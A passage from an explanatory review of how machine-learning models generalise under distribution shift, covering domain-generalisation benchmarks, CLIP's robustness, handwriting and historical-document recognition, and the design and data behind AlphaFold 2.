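Averaged over the seven collections, no method beat plain training by more than one point under any tuning rule. The small advantages came mostly from the coloured digits. When tuned on the hidden domain, IRM gained 11.7 points over plain training on the coloured digits but was about 1.8 points worse on average over the other six. When tuned on the training domains, it had no advantage even on the coloured digits (51.8 against 52.0 per cent), because a model that uses colour scores well on held-out examples from those domains.

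Plain training in DomainBed also beat the best earlier published results on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7 per cent, against 84.5 for the best earlier result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the gains mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Improvements made for ordinary accuracy therefore helped with new domains at least as much as objectives designed for distribution shift did. These improvements are also changes to the algorithm, so the result does not mean that algorithms are unimportant.

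Equal scores could mean that plain training is the best anyone can do or that it is merely as bad as the alternatives, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise both possibilities. They also doubt some of their own datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds generate different settings from those behind the published results. Still, the three repetitions each used new random choices, so the main finding is less likely to depend on one lucky draw.

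*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) compared such methods with plain training on ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one task, finding tumours in tissue slides, plain training gave 93.2 per cent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3 per cent on slides from a new hospital. On the new hospital's slides, worst-group optimisation scored 68.4, IRM 64.2 and CORAL 59.5. Repeated runs varied by 6 to 8 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but none of them closed the gap. In another task, detecting abusive online comments that mention different groups of people, worst-group optimisation raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent. The method assumes that the test groups appear in the training data, which was true of the comments but not of the new hospital.

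### Natural changes in photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so higher accuracy on shifted photographs may only reflect a better classifier overall. They therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted photographs exceeds what this trend predicts. Most techniques provided no effective robustness to natural shifts, even those that helped with artificial noise or blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases, though much of the accuracy loss remained.

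Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute part of this. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 kinds of object from ImageNet. A standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified 7.9 per cent of ordinary photographs of these objects and 63.9 per cent of the renditions. Combining two forms of augmentation reduced the error on renditions to 53.2 per cent. One of them, DeepAugment, passes each training image through a network with deliberately altered weights, which distorts textures but leaves the object recognisable. A larger network, ResNet-152, reduced the error to 58.7 per cent without special augmentation. These are real renditions, so an algorithmic change can help with a natural shift.

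The same techniques helped little when the country changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2 per cent of similar photographs, 28.6 per cent of those taken with an older camera and 56.7 per cent of those taken in France. The best augmentation lowered the French figure only to 55.4 per cent, and three others raised it. Distorting American photographs does not show a network what French architecture looks like. No method tested in the study helped with every shift.

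Hendrycks and colleagues' results on larger datasets again show that having more data is different from covering more kinds of data. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 percentage points. Pretraining a different, larger network on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered its error on renditions from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent. ImageNet's collectors had excluded drawings and paintings, while Instagram contains many. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore doubt that renditions were out-of-distribution inputs for the second model.

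### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, made this question more pressing. The model learns to pick out each picture's caption from many others, and classifies a new picture by comparing it with descriptions of the possible answers. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with an ordinary network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2 per cent. On the renditions, CLIP scored 88.9 per cent and the ordinary network 37.7.

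CLIP differed from that network in both its algorithm and its data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of picture in it, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the objective that matches pictures with captions. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP-style model on them. This model lacked CLIP's robustness. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training pictures were the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

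This is the kind of substitution test that the comparison between ResNet-50 and BiT lacked, and it strongly supports the data-side view for CLIP. It doesn't show how diverse data help. CLIP may have learned general features of objects, or it may have seen many paintings and sketches like the test images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these explanations by removing pictures from a large web collection until its closest matches to the test images were no closer than ImageNet's. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but kept most of their accuracy, so close matches could not explain all of CLIP's advantage.

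Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a stricter experiment for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), dividing web pictures by style and training CLIP only on natural photographs. Accuracy on renditions fell substantially, and they concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise comes from training examples in the test's own style. In the earlier experiment, a model could still learn from sketches that did not closely resemble any test image, whereas this one removed sketches altogether. Together, the results suggest that a model can learn a style without near-copies of the test images, but that learning it from photographs alone remains difficult.

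### Why plain training does well

In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated when plain training would be enough. When people label pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label tends to be the same everywhere. Plain training can then find a rule that works in every domain, if the data and the network are adequate. An invariance penalty can help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy for a model that reads X-rays.

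Plain training also does well on tabular data about people, but perhaps for almost the opposite reason. Reddy and colleagues compared methods on eight such datasets, for tasks such as predicting hospital readmission or whether a household receives food stamps. The plain methods were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and an ordinary neural network. VREX, a method built for distribution shift, penalises differences in error between the training domains. The table gives average accuracy.

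| | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Worst-group | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 59.7% | 63.1% |

These figures average five random choices of settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning, so they probably overstate the disadvantage of IRM and VREX. The choice of algorithm mattered even though the special objectives did not help. With plain training, XGBoost beat the neural network by 3.7 points in new domains, more than the network's lead over worst-group optimisation.

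Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may influence both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When the policy differs between states, the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them can all change together. The relation that stays stable across states then includes the policy, which is not in the model's data. A method that keeps only what is common to all states may discard information about the policy that plain training can use.

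Their comparison of input variables fits this account. XGBoost was 69.9 per cent accurate in new domains when it used only the variables thought to cause the outcome, and 77.0 per cent accurate when it used all the variables. The drop in accuracy between familiar and new domains also shrank, from 11.3 to 8.2 percentage points. If a model needed only causal variables to generalise, adding the others should have made that drop larger.

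The evidence that hidden variables are responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the recorded variables are known, and obtain 2.1 for food stamps. This is too high to take literally, because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information. Finding several kinds of shift at once also does not show that they share a hidden cause.

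### Failures that averages hide

Nearly all of these comparisons use average accuracy in the new domain, which can hide the failures that the special methods were meant to prevent. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for examples that reverse the usual trend, in which models that are more accurate on familiar inputs are also more accurate on shifted ones. Their method, OODSelect, found coherent subsets, in some cases more than half of the test set, on which the models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs did worse. Misleading features may therefore matter more in practice than the usual trend suggests.

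Because OODSelect looks for reversals, the size of these subsets does not estimate how often models fail in general. It does show that average accuracy can be good even when further ordinary improvement makes models worse on a large group of inputs. An office that chose its digit reader by average accuracy might not notice that the model with the higher average read one group of customers' sevens worse. Worst-group optimisation could help these customers, but only after someone had identified them.

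To make a convincing case against plain training, a special method would have to beat it by several points on a range of natural shifts, with the same pretraining and tuning effort, and without using the new domain to choose settings. The gain would have to appear in the worst subgroups as well as in the average. The conclusion about CLIP would change if a new algorithm trained only on photographs recognised sketches and paintings as accurately as a model trained on them.

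## Checking the deployment context: handwriting recognition in use

Better training methods and larger datasets can help only if the input contains enough information for a correct answer. An office can check this easily by giving an expert reader exactly what the model receives, at the same resolution and cropping. If the expert cannot read this input but can read the original form, the office should pass the missing information to the model before changing the training data or the algorithm.

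The check is more informative when the expert fails, because an expert's success does not show whether the training data or the algorithm is at fault. When someone with decades of reading experience cannot tell what a mark means, training a model on more such marks is unlikely to help. It sometimes does, because a program can measure differences in grey that people overlook. If the expert cannot read the original either, somebody has to ask the writer or leave the entry blank.

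### One stroke with three readings

A vertical stroke with a small hook at the top could be a 1, a lower-case l or a 7. In an invented example, people draw this shape for 3 per cent of their ones, 3 per cent of their l's and 2 per cent of their sevens. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each reading is proportional to its percentage multiplied by how common the character is in that position.

| What the program knows | 1 | l | 7 |
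|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mark | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| It begins a year of birth, "_984" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| It is the second letter of a first name, "A_ice" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| It begins a house number, "_4" | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| The same house number, and this writer rarely hooks a 1 | 18% | 0% | 82% |

If the three characters are equally common, as the first row assumes, no algorithm that sees only the mark can be right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, however many examples it learns from. In the fourth row, 60 per cent of such house numbers begin with a 1 and 40 per cent with a 7, so the weights are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. In the last row, the writer's other 1s show that she hooks them a tenth as often as most people do, so the weight for a 1 falls to 0.18 and 7 becomes the better answer.

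The mark is identical in every row. A program loses the other information in the row when it cuts a form into single characters and discards where each one came from.

### Images that are too small

Resizing can also remove information from an image before the model processes it. *A Free Lunch?* (Kiessling, 2026) adapts PP-OCRv6, a compact general-purpose text recogniser, to historical documents. The recogniser's standard settings shrink every line of text to 48 pixels high and 320 wide, and the network produces one output for every eight pixels of width, or 40 per line. That is too few for most historical manuscripts, so no training data could have made the standard version work on them.

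Kiessling let the width vary with the line and compared two heights. The table gives character error rates on medieval French, Latin and Spanish. This rate is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text.

| Model | 48 pixels high | 96 pixels high |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (0.68 million weights) | 24.05% | 12.57% |
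| Small (3.22 million) | 19.28% | 10.54% |
| Medium (15.86 million) | 18.35% | 10.10% |

Doubling the image height lowered the error by 8 to 11 points, because the taller images preserved fine strokes, accents and abbreviation marks. Replacing the tiny model with the medium one lowered the error by 5.7 points at the smaller height and 2.5 at the larger. The tiny model with taller images beat the medium model with shorter ones. Kiessling retrained the models for each height, so the training images changed too, but the manuscripts and labels stayed the same. In preliminary trials, images taller than 96 pixels did not improve results further.

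### Field rules and word lists

A list of permitted answers is more useful the more wrong readings it excludes. A list of valid postal codes rules out more than half of all five-digit numbers, but rules for cheque amounts exclude far less. In Wagstaff's tests on whole handwritten amounts, the best classifier misread 3.32 per cent of them, but gave only 0.06 per cent an impossible leading zero. A rule against such zeros would therefore catch about one error in fifty.

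The errors that remain can be expensive. One of Wagstaff's weaker classifiers overstated amounts by $37 on average, and its largest error was about $61,000. All the classifiers overstated amounts on average, possibly because a 1 at the front of an amount can only be misread as a larger digit or as a zero, which is impossible in that position.

Cheques give the amount in words as well as figures, so a bank can check one against the other, since two independent misreadings would rarely agree. But the words are hard to read. In *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (2025), GPT-4 had an average character error rate of 7.0 per cent over eight cheque fields, and handwritten names and spelled-out amounts were among the worst. Small errors did little harm there because the system used the text only to locate each field, but they would matter much more in a program that paid out the money.

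### Refusing the doubtful cases

A recogniser doesn't have to be right about every input if it can pass some to a person. The best-known early example is a commercial cheque reader. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that it read several million cheques a day.

The digits of an amount often touch, so it can be unclear where one ends and the next begins. The program therefore builds a graph of several ways to cut the amount into pieces. Each path through the graph is one way to cut and label the whole amount, and the program chooses the path with the best total score. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, a companion paper by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, explains that the character recognisers and the graph models were trained together on whole documents, which meant that a bad cut could influence how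 the recogniser learned.

The cheque-reading system had to read at least 50 per cent of cheques correctly and at most 1 per cent incorrectly, and it could reject the rest. According to Princeton lecture slides on *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, it read 82 per cent correctly and 1 per cent incorrectly, and rejected 17 per cent. It therefore misread about 1.2 per cent of the cheques it accepted. The test used business cheques with machine-printed amounts, so it is better evidence of the value of letting a system reject cheques than of the system's skill at reading handwriting.

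A system evaluated in 2013 on the 1930 US census combined refusal with word lists to read cursive handwriting. FamilySearch, a genealogical organisation, wanted to know how much of its typing a machine could take over. *Handwritten information extraction from historical census documents*, by Nion, Menasri and colleagues, describes running the system on 8 million snippets, each an image of one cell in a census table. To read a name, the system combined the image with how common each first name and surname was in that state, so it could read the same smudged surname differently in Minnesota and Louisiana.

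| Field | Share read by machine | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | 100% | 26% |
| Full name | 70% | 10% |
| Fields with few possible answers, such as sex | 100% | 2–6% |
| Fields with few possible answers, such as sex | 90% | below 1% |

People typing the full names also made errors in about 10 per cent of them. If the machine's 10 per cent counts only the entries it accepted, the accepted 70 of every 100 names contained 7 errors. The other 30 must have contained the remaining 19 errors, a rate of 63 per cent, so the confidence score separated good readings from bad ones well. People typing the rejected names would probably make more errors than usual, since some of those names are hard for anyone to read.

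A recogniser's confidence scores are less reliable on unfamiliar material. The training data for PP-OCRv6 excludes lines that an earlier recogniser read with a confidence below 0.80. Kiessling found that this rule would reject 17 per cent of his French, Latin and Spanish lines, compared with about 3 per cent of the original material. His medium model later read just over half of the lines below the threshold with a character error rate of 15 per cent or less, and reproduced some perfectly. An archive that kept a threshold chosen for modern print might therefore send many readable lines to its staff.

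### Asking the writer to change

When people use a recognizer on their own handwriting, they can change how they write to suit it. Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that went on sale in 1993, was designed to read its owner's ordinary handwriting, and its mistakes were widely mocked. Palm's Pilot, introduced in 1996, required its owners to learn Graffiti, a simplified alphabet in which nearly every character is a single stroke (an A, for instance, has no crossbar).

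Graffiti removed several ambiguities before the recogniser had to deal with them. People wrote one character at a time in a small area of the screen, so the recogniser did not have to find the boundaries between letters. The area also had separate parts for letters and digits, so a plain downward stroke was an I in one part and a 1 in the other.

This approach moves some of the work to the user. It suits people who write on their own device every day, but a bank cannot teach its customers a new alphabet, and the 1930 census records are already written. The two products are also a poor substitution test, because they differed in price, size and software as well as in their rules for writing. Apple's new recogniser in 1996 made the Newton considerably better at reading printed letters, so a better algorithm could also have fixed some of the early failures.

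### Adapting to one writer

If the writers cannot change how they write, the model can adapt to one person's handwriting. This requires labelled lines of that person's writing, which are training data but have to come from the place where the model is used. That setting also provides the information that one person wrote the whole page.

Kiessling adapted two pretrained recognisers to each of four manuscript pages and tested them on other lines from the same page. A conventional recogniser improved on all four pages after 20 labelled lines. PP-OCRv6 became worse after 20 lines. It improved on one page after 40 lines and on two others after 80, but never improved on the fourth. It still made fewer errors than the conventional recogniser on every page from 40 lines onwards, because it had made fewer errors before adaptation. A specialist may be able to label 20 lines in half an hour, but an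 archive should check that the labelled lines improve the model before using the adapted version.

Adapting a model to one kind of material can also make it worse on another. Kiessling's medium model had a character error rate of 12.4 per cent on Czech, which rose to 18.1 per cent after he trained it further on a large collection of medieval manuscripts that included no Czech. An office that adapts a model should therefore keep the original for other forms.

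### What predicts failure on a new collection

Archives often have to read manuscripts for which they have no labelled lines or word list. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024), in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, tested eight recognisers in this situation. They used seven collections: modern English and French handwriting by hundreds of writers, George Washington's letters, Jeremy Bentham's papers, a medieval Latin manuscript, a Spanish manuscript of 1545 and a set of old German records. They trained each model from random weights on each collection separately and tested it on the other six, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 tests.

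On new pages from the collection that supplied the training data, the models' average character error rates ranged from 5.3 to 9.7 per cent, excluding runs in which training failed. On unfamiliar collections they ranged from 37.4 to 53.9 per cent. The figures for unfamiliar collections are optimistic, because they use the best of the six possible training collections for each test. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The tests used no word lists or later corrections, so the results show what the recognisers can do without help from the context.

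To explain the errors, they measured two kinds of difference between collections. For visual divergence, they trained an autoencoder on the images of the source collection. This network compresses a line image to 512 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If φ is the autoencoder and x₁ to x_m are images from the target collection, the divergence is the average squared difference between each image and its reconstruction,

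(1/m) × [‖φ(x₁) − x₁‖² + … + ‖φ(x_m) − x_m‖²].

An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild modern pen strokes should have more trouble with medieval ones.

Textual divergence compares how often each sequence of characters occurs. For sequences of a given length, with frequencies P in the source and Q in the target, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all sequences of

P × log(P/Q).

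The researchers averaged this over lengths of one to five characters. Suppose a source uses only the letters "a" and "b", equally often, while in the target 90% of the letters are "a" and the rest are "b". For single letters, the result is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, compared with 0 if the frequencies were identical.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then used factor analysis, which explains why many measurements rise and fall together in terms of a few hidden quantities. The error on new collections had a correlation of 0.62 with the factor linked to textual divergence and −0.3 with the factor linked to visual divergence. The negative correlation means that the error was slightly lower when visual divergence was higher, although they interpret it as a sign that visual differences have a modest harmful effect.

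The visual measure is probably at fault. Its factor also correlated at 0.8 with the autoencoder's error on held-out images from the source collection, where there is no change of collection. The measure therefore seems to partly reflect how hard images are to compress. The statistics also rest on less evidence than the number of tests suggests, since the 336 results come from only 42 pairs of collections.

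Individual pairs suggest that appearance matters at least as much as language. The table gives character error rates for CRNN and VAN, the two recognisers with the lowest average error.

| Training collection | Test collection | What stays similar | CRNN | VAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern French | Modern English | Period | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| Bentham's papers | Modern English | Language | 34.9% | 37.2% |
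| Modern English | Modern French | Period | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Modern English | Bentham's papers | Language | 25.3% | 26.6% |

CRNN had almost the same errors on pairs with a common language as on pairs from the same period, and VAN did better on pairs from the same period. If text mattered much more than appearance, the pairs with a common language should have had clearly lower errors. The modern French collection also has far more writers than Bentham's papers, which may have helped in the first row.

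Artificial training images support the same conclusion. The researchers rendered text in 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting and trained the models on these images instead of real manuscripts. The error on real collections fell by about 6 points on average, even when the training text was in a different language from the test text, and by more than 11 points when the languages matched. Varied shapes and familiar text both seem to help, although the number of training lines also changed.

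The same measurements can give an archive a rough estimate of a model's error rate before anyone has transcribed a page. When the researchers used only quantities that require no labels from the new collection, their estimates were off by an average of 10.9 percentage points. That is accurate enough to identify a model that will probably be useless on a new manuscript, but not to choose between two models with error rates of 35 and 40 per cent.

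### When knowledge of language helps and when it harms

The text affects recognition errors partly through the recogniser's language model, which helps tell "clear" from "dear" but also pushes the answer towards common words when the writer used a rare one. Nion and colleagues removed very rare names from their 1920 census lists because many were probably typing errors. Anyone who really had such a name, and did not appear elsewhere in the lists, would have received a more common one.

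Some recognisers learn these expectations without a separate language model. An autoregressive recogniser predicts each character from the image and the characters it has already predicted, so it learns which letters usually follow one another. Recognisers that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) score the characters at each position along the line and merge the results. They have no explicit model of the language. In Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza's tests on new collections, the CTC models had an average error of 40.4 per cent and the autoregressive models 48.7 per cent. All four autoregressive models failed to train properly on the smallest collection, so a greater need for data may explain part of this gap.

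Large language models favour likely wording much more strongly. Kiessling compared his adapted medium model, which has no strong language model, with Medusa, a recogniser built on a general model with about nine billion weights and tuned by its developers for medieval manuscripts. Medusa has more than 500 times as many weights as the medium model.

| Language | Medium PP-OCRv6: characters wrong | Medusa: characters wrong | Medium PP-OCRv6: words wrong | Medusa: words wrong |
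|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3.4% | 3.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| Latin | 8.7% | 13.1% | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| Occitan | 6.6% | 5.7% | 36.0% | 21.9% |
| Czech | 18.1% | 15.7% | 70.3% | 64.9% |

Medusa's training data included a lot of Occitan and Czech, whereas PP-OCRv6's held no Occitan and very little Czech. On Occitan the two models made similar numbers of character errors, but Medusa got far more words completely right, as would be expected if it had learned Occitan vocabulary. On Latin, Medusa had more wrong characters per wrong word than the other model, which would happen if it sometimes replaced a whole word with a plausible alternative. Medusa's developers had reported lower error rates than Kiessling could reproduce with their software, so its true performance may be better than these results.

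The language can also stay the same while the letter shapes change. Many Indian manuscripts, for example, contain Sanskrit written in different scripts. In *UniLipi*, Ghosh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained one recogniser to transcribe 13 scripts into the same Roman notation. What the model learns about Sanskrit from one script can then help it read another, and software can convert the transcription back to the original script.

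### General and specialised systems in 2026

General multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, now read many kinds of handwriting without special training. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages, 63 per cent of them handwritten. The table gives character error rates for some of the systems.

| System | Type | Printed | Handwritten |
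|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 17.6% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 53.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion weights) | General | 31.6% | 54.9% |
| Azure Layout | Specialised | 30.8% | 49.1% |
| Churro | Specialised | 41.0% | 58.1% |
| PeroOCR | Specialised | 53.2% | 73.9% |

The two best systems for handwriting were general models, but the other general models did no better than Azure Layout. On modern English handwriting, Gemini and Azure Layout had nearly the same error rates, 4.0 and 3.9 per cent. The tests mostly use whole pages, so a system that reads the columns in the wrong order can score badly even if it recognises every letter. That may be why Claude did worse on print than on handwriting. Boillet and colleagues tested the systems in early 2026, so the ranking does not cover later models.

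*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) compared seven general and six specialised systems on 77,572 images of English, Chinese and handwritten mathematics. The best general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an overall character error rate of 30.9 per cent, and the best specialised one, Nanonets-OCR2, had 42.3 per cent. On English text, their outputs were almost equally close to the correct transcription. The error rates are higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers chose the public images that an older Qwen model had read badly. This selection also makes the test less fair to related models.

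Their labels keep the writer's own mistakes, which revealed that some models corrected errors in pupils' mathematics or added steps the pupils had not written. Most tests miss this failure. If a pupil writes 3 × 4 = 14 and the program transcribes 12, the teacher never learns of the mistake. Corrected spelling could help someone searching old letters, though, so whether a correction counts as an error depends on how people use the output. Still, a user who wants corrections can apply them later, while nobody can recover the original from a corrected transcription alone.

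It is harder to say how often systems invent text. On Chinese handwriting, the general model DeepSeek-VL2 had a character error rate of 134 per cent, which is possible only if the output contains many extra characters. These could be invented sentences or one repeated phrase. Boillet and colleagues counted inventions directly, but in only five documents. Five of the systems they tested invented text in one or two documents (GPT-5.1 in one), and Gemini and Claude invented none. With so small a sample, even a system that invents text in 45 per cent of documents would have a 5 per cent chance of inventing none.

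The systems that Kargaran and colleagues found answering in the wrong script also invented text. Averaged over all the scripts, they did so 68 per cent of the time and returned nothing only 6 per cent of the time, although the test images used computer fonts, which should be easier to read than handwriting. One system, dots.ocr, returned nothing in 42 per cent of cases. In an archive, a blank page is better than fluent text in the wrong alphabet, because the blank alerts somebody to the problem.

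Kargaran and colleagues also tested whether more context would help by giving GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact characters that appeared in the image. Across 149 scripts, the share of sentences it read almost perfectly rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and 125 scripts showed no change. For Chinese characters, the share rose by more than 20 points. GPT-4.1 had already learned these characters, and the list helped it distinguish common ones from rare ones that looked similar. For most of the other scripts, the list could not make up for the lack of training.

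## Single protein chains: what AlphaFold 2 owed to its design and to its data

Protein structure prediction shows what a better algorithm can achieve when nobody can quickly enlarge the training data. An archive whose text recogniser fails on an unfamiliar script can pay someone to transcribe a few pages, but protein structures are much harder to obtain.

The field also has a reliable test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years its organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so no team can have trained on the answers. They send the competing teams only the sequences, and the teams have three weeks to return predictions.

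CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), a review of the system, takes a score of 70 to mean that the overall shape is correct and 90 to mean that the atomic detail is correct. The table gives median scores from the review. The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures.

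| | All targets | Hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best method, 2016 | | about 40 |
| First AlphaFold, 2018 | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 92.4 | 87 |

### What changed between 2018 and 2020

The median rose by 24 points on all targets and by 28 on the hardest. The algorithm's share of this gain depends on what else changed in those two years.

AlphaFold 2's design was almost completely different from that of the first AlphaFold, which was a convolutional network with 220 blocks of layers and 21 million weights, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. The earlier network predicted distances between amino acids from statistics about the alignment, such as which columns vary together, and a separate procedure fitted a structure to those distances. The distances could contradict one another, and the network could not learn from errors in the final structure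 because the two steps were not trained together. Convolution also favours relationships between neighbours, which suited proteins poorly because amino acids at opposite ends of a chain may touch. AlphaFold 2 works from the alignment itself, can relate any two positions directly, and is trained as a whole on the final coordinates.

The supply of experimental structures changed much less. The PDB held around 140,000 structures in 2018, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper. By 2021 it held about 175,000. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018, so none of that growth was in its training data. The model could still use newer structures as templates, which are known structures of related proteins that it receives along with the alignment.

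The sequence databases are a more serious complication. AlphaFold 2 used a new collection, BFD, which covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from soil and seawater samples. Jumper and colleagues measured what such collections contributed by rerunning the same trained models on the CASP proteins with smaller alignments. Leaving out BFD lowered the mean score by 0.4 points, and leaving out MGnify, another collection of environmental sequences, lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. The two collections mostly supply the same information, so either one nearly makes up for the loss of the other.

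The two collections might explain about a quarter of the 24-point rise, if the first AlphaFold had benefited from neither. The figure is rough because it compares a mean with medians from different sets of proteins. The older network might also have gained more or less from the extra sequences than AlphaFold 2 did.

Comparing AlphaFold 2 with its rivals of 2020 comes closer to a substitution test, because all the teams predicted the same proteins and could download the same structures. Several also used BFD. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst-placed 5 per cent of each chain, while the next best team's was 2.8. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that the first AlphaFold led the runner-up by 52.8 to 36.6 in CASP's summed scores for the hardest targets of 2018. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold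 2's lead in 2020 as 244.0 to 92.1. The totals for the two years cover different kinds of target, but a lead as large as AlphaFold 2's over teams with much the same public data is hard to attribute to the data.

Another team soon came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with RoseTTAFold, a different network built on related ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes how it passes information between the sequence, a map of distances and a set of coordinates. The improvement therefore did not depend on anything only DeepMind had.

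*OpenProteinSet* reports the opposite experiment, which kept AlphaFold 2's architecture but retrained it on PDB structures released up to December 2021, more than three and a half years after the original cut-off. On 90 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit) from the CASP of 2022, the retrained model had a mean score of 73.8 and the original 74.6. The extra structures brought no visible gain, though the test could have missed a small one, since each mean is uncertain by about 5 points. The retrained model also learned partly from the original model's predictions, which may have made the two more alike.

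### From an alignment to a shape

The Evoformer, AlphaFold 2's main network, has 48 blocks with the same layout. Each block updates both the alignment and the table of pairs.

Each block first updates the alignment using attention, a calculation in which each entry gathers information from other entries and the network learns how much weight to give each one. The pair table influences these weights, so two positions that already seem close exchange more information.

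The block then looks for coevolution. In simplified form, it computes for each pair of positions i and j

a₁ᵢ × b₁ⱼ + a₂ᵢ × b₂ⱼ + … + a_Nᵢ × b_Nⱼ,

where a and b are numbers that the network derives from the entries of the N proteins in the alignment. Suppose they are simply +1 for a positive charge and −1 for a negative one. If positions 12 and 57 carry opposite charges in all of 100 relatives, the sum is −100. For two unrelated positions, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The actual network learns which properties to multiply instead of following a fixed formula for correlation.

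Finally, the block adjusts the pairs in triangles, which helps to keep them consistent with a single solid shape.

The structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle that can move and turn freely, and starts with all the triangles at the same point. A geometric form of attention lets each triangle gather information from the others, giving more weight to those nearby. The module then calculates a shift and a rotation for each triangle, and repeats these steps. The triangles need not form an unbroken chain along the way, so the module can improve one part of the protein without having to move everything attached to it.

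The training objective compares the predicted and true structures from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn. Let p_ki be the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, and t_ki its true position from the same viewpoint. The error is the average, over all k and i, of

min(c, |p_ki − t_ki|),

where the cap c prevents a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. This objective penalises a mirror image of the correct structure. An objective based only on distances would not, because a shape and its mirror image have the same distances between their parts.

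### Removing parts of the design

Jumper and colleagues tested these choices by training altered versions of the network. They scored the versions on 87 domains from CASP and on 2,261 newer PDB chains for which the older archive held at most partial templates. They concluded that many different mechanisms contribute to the accuracy, and some of these overlap. For example, the network updates the pair table through triangles in two ways, and it produces accurate structures with either one alone but does better with both. Feeding the output back through the network improves accuracy markedly and adds little training time.

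Explicit physical simulation contributed little to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. After the network predicts a structure, a conventional simulation adjusts the atoms slightly to repair impossible bonds and overlaps. This makes the structure more chemically plausible but no closer to the true one by the usual measures.

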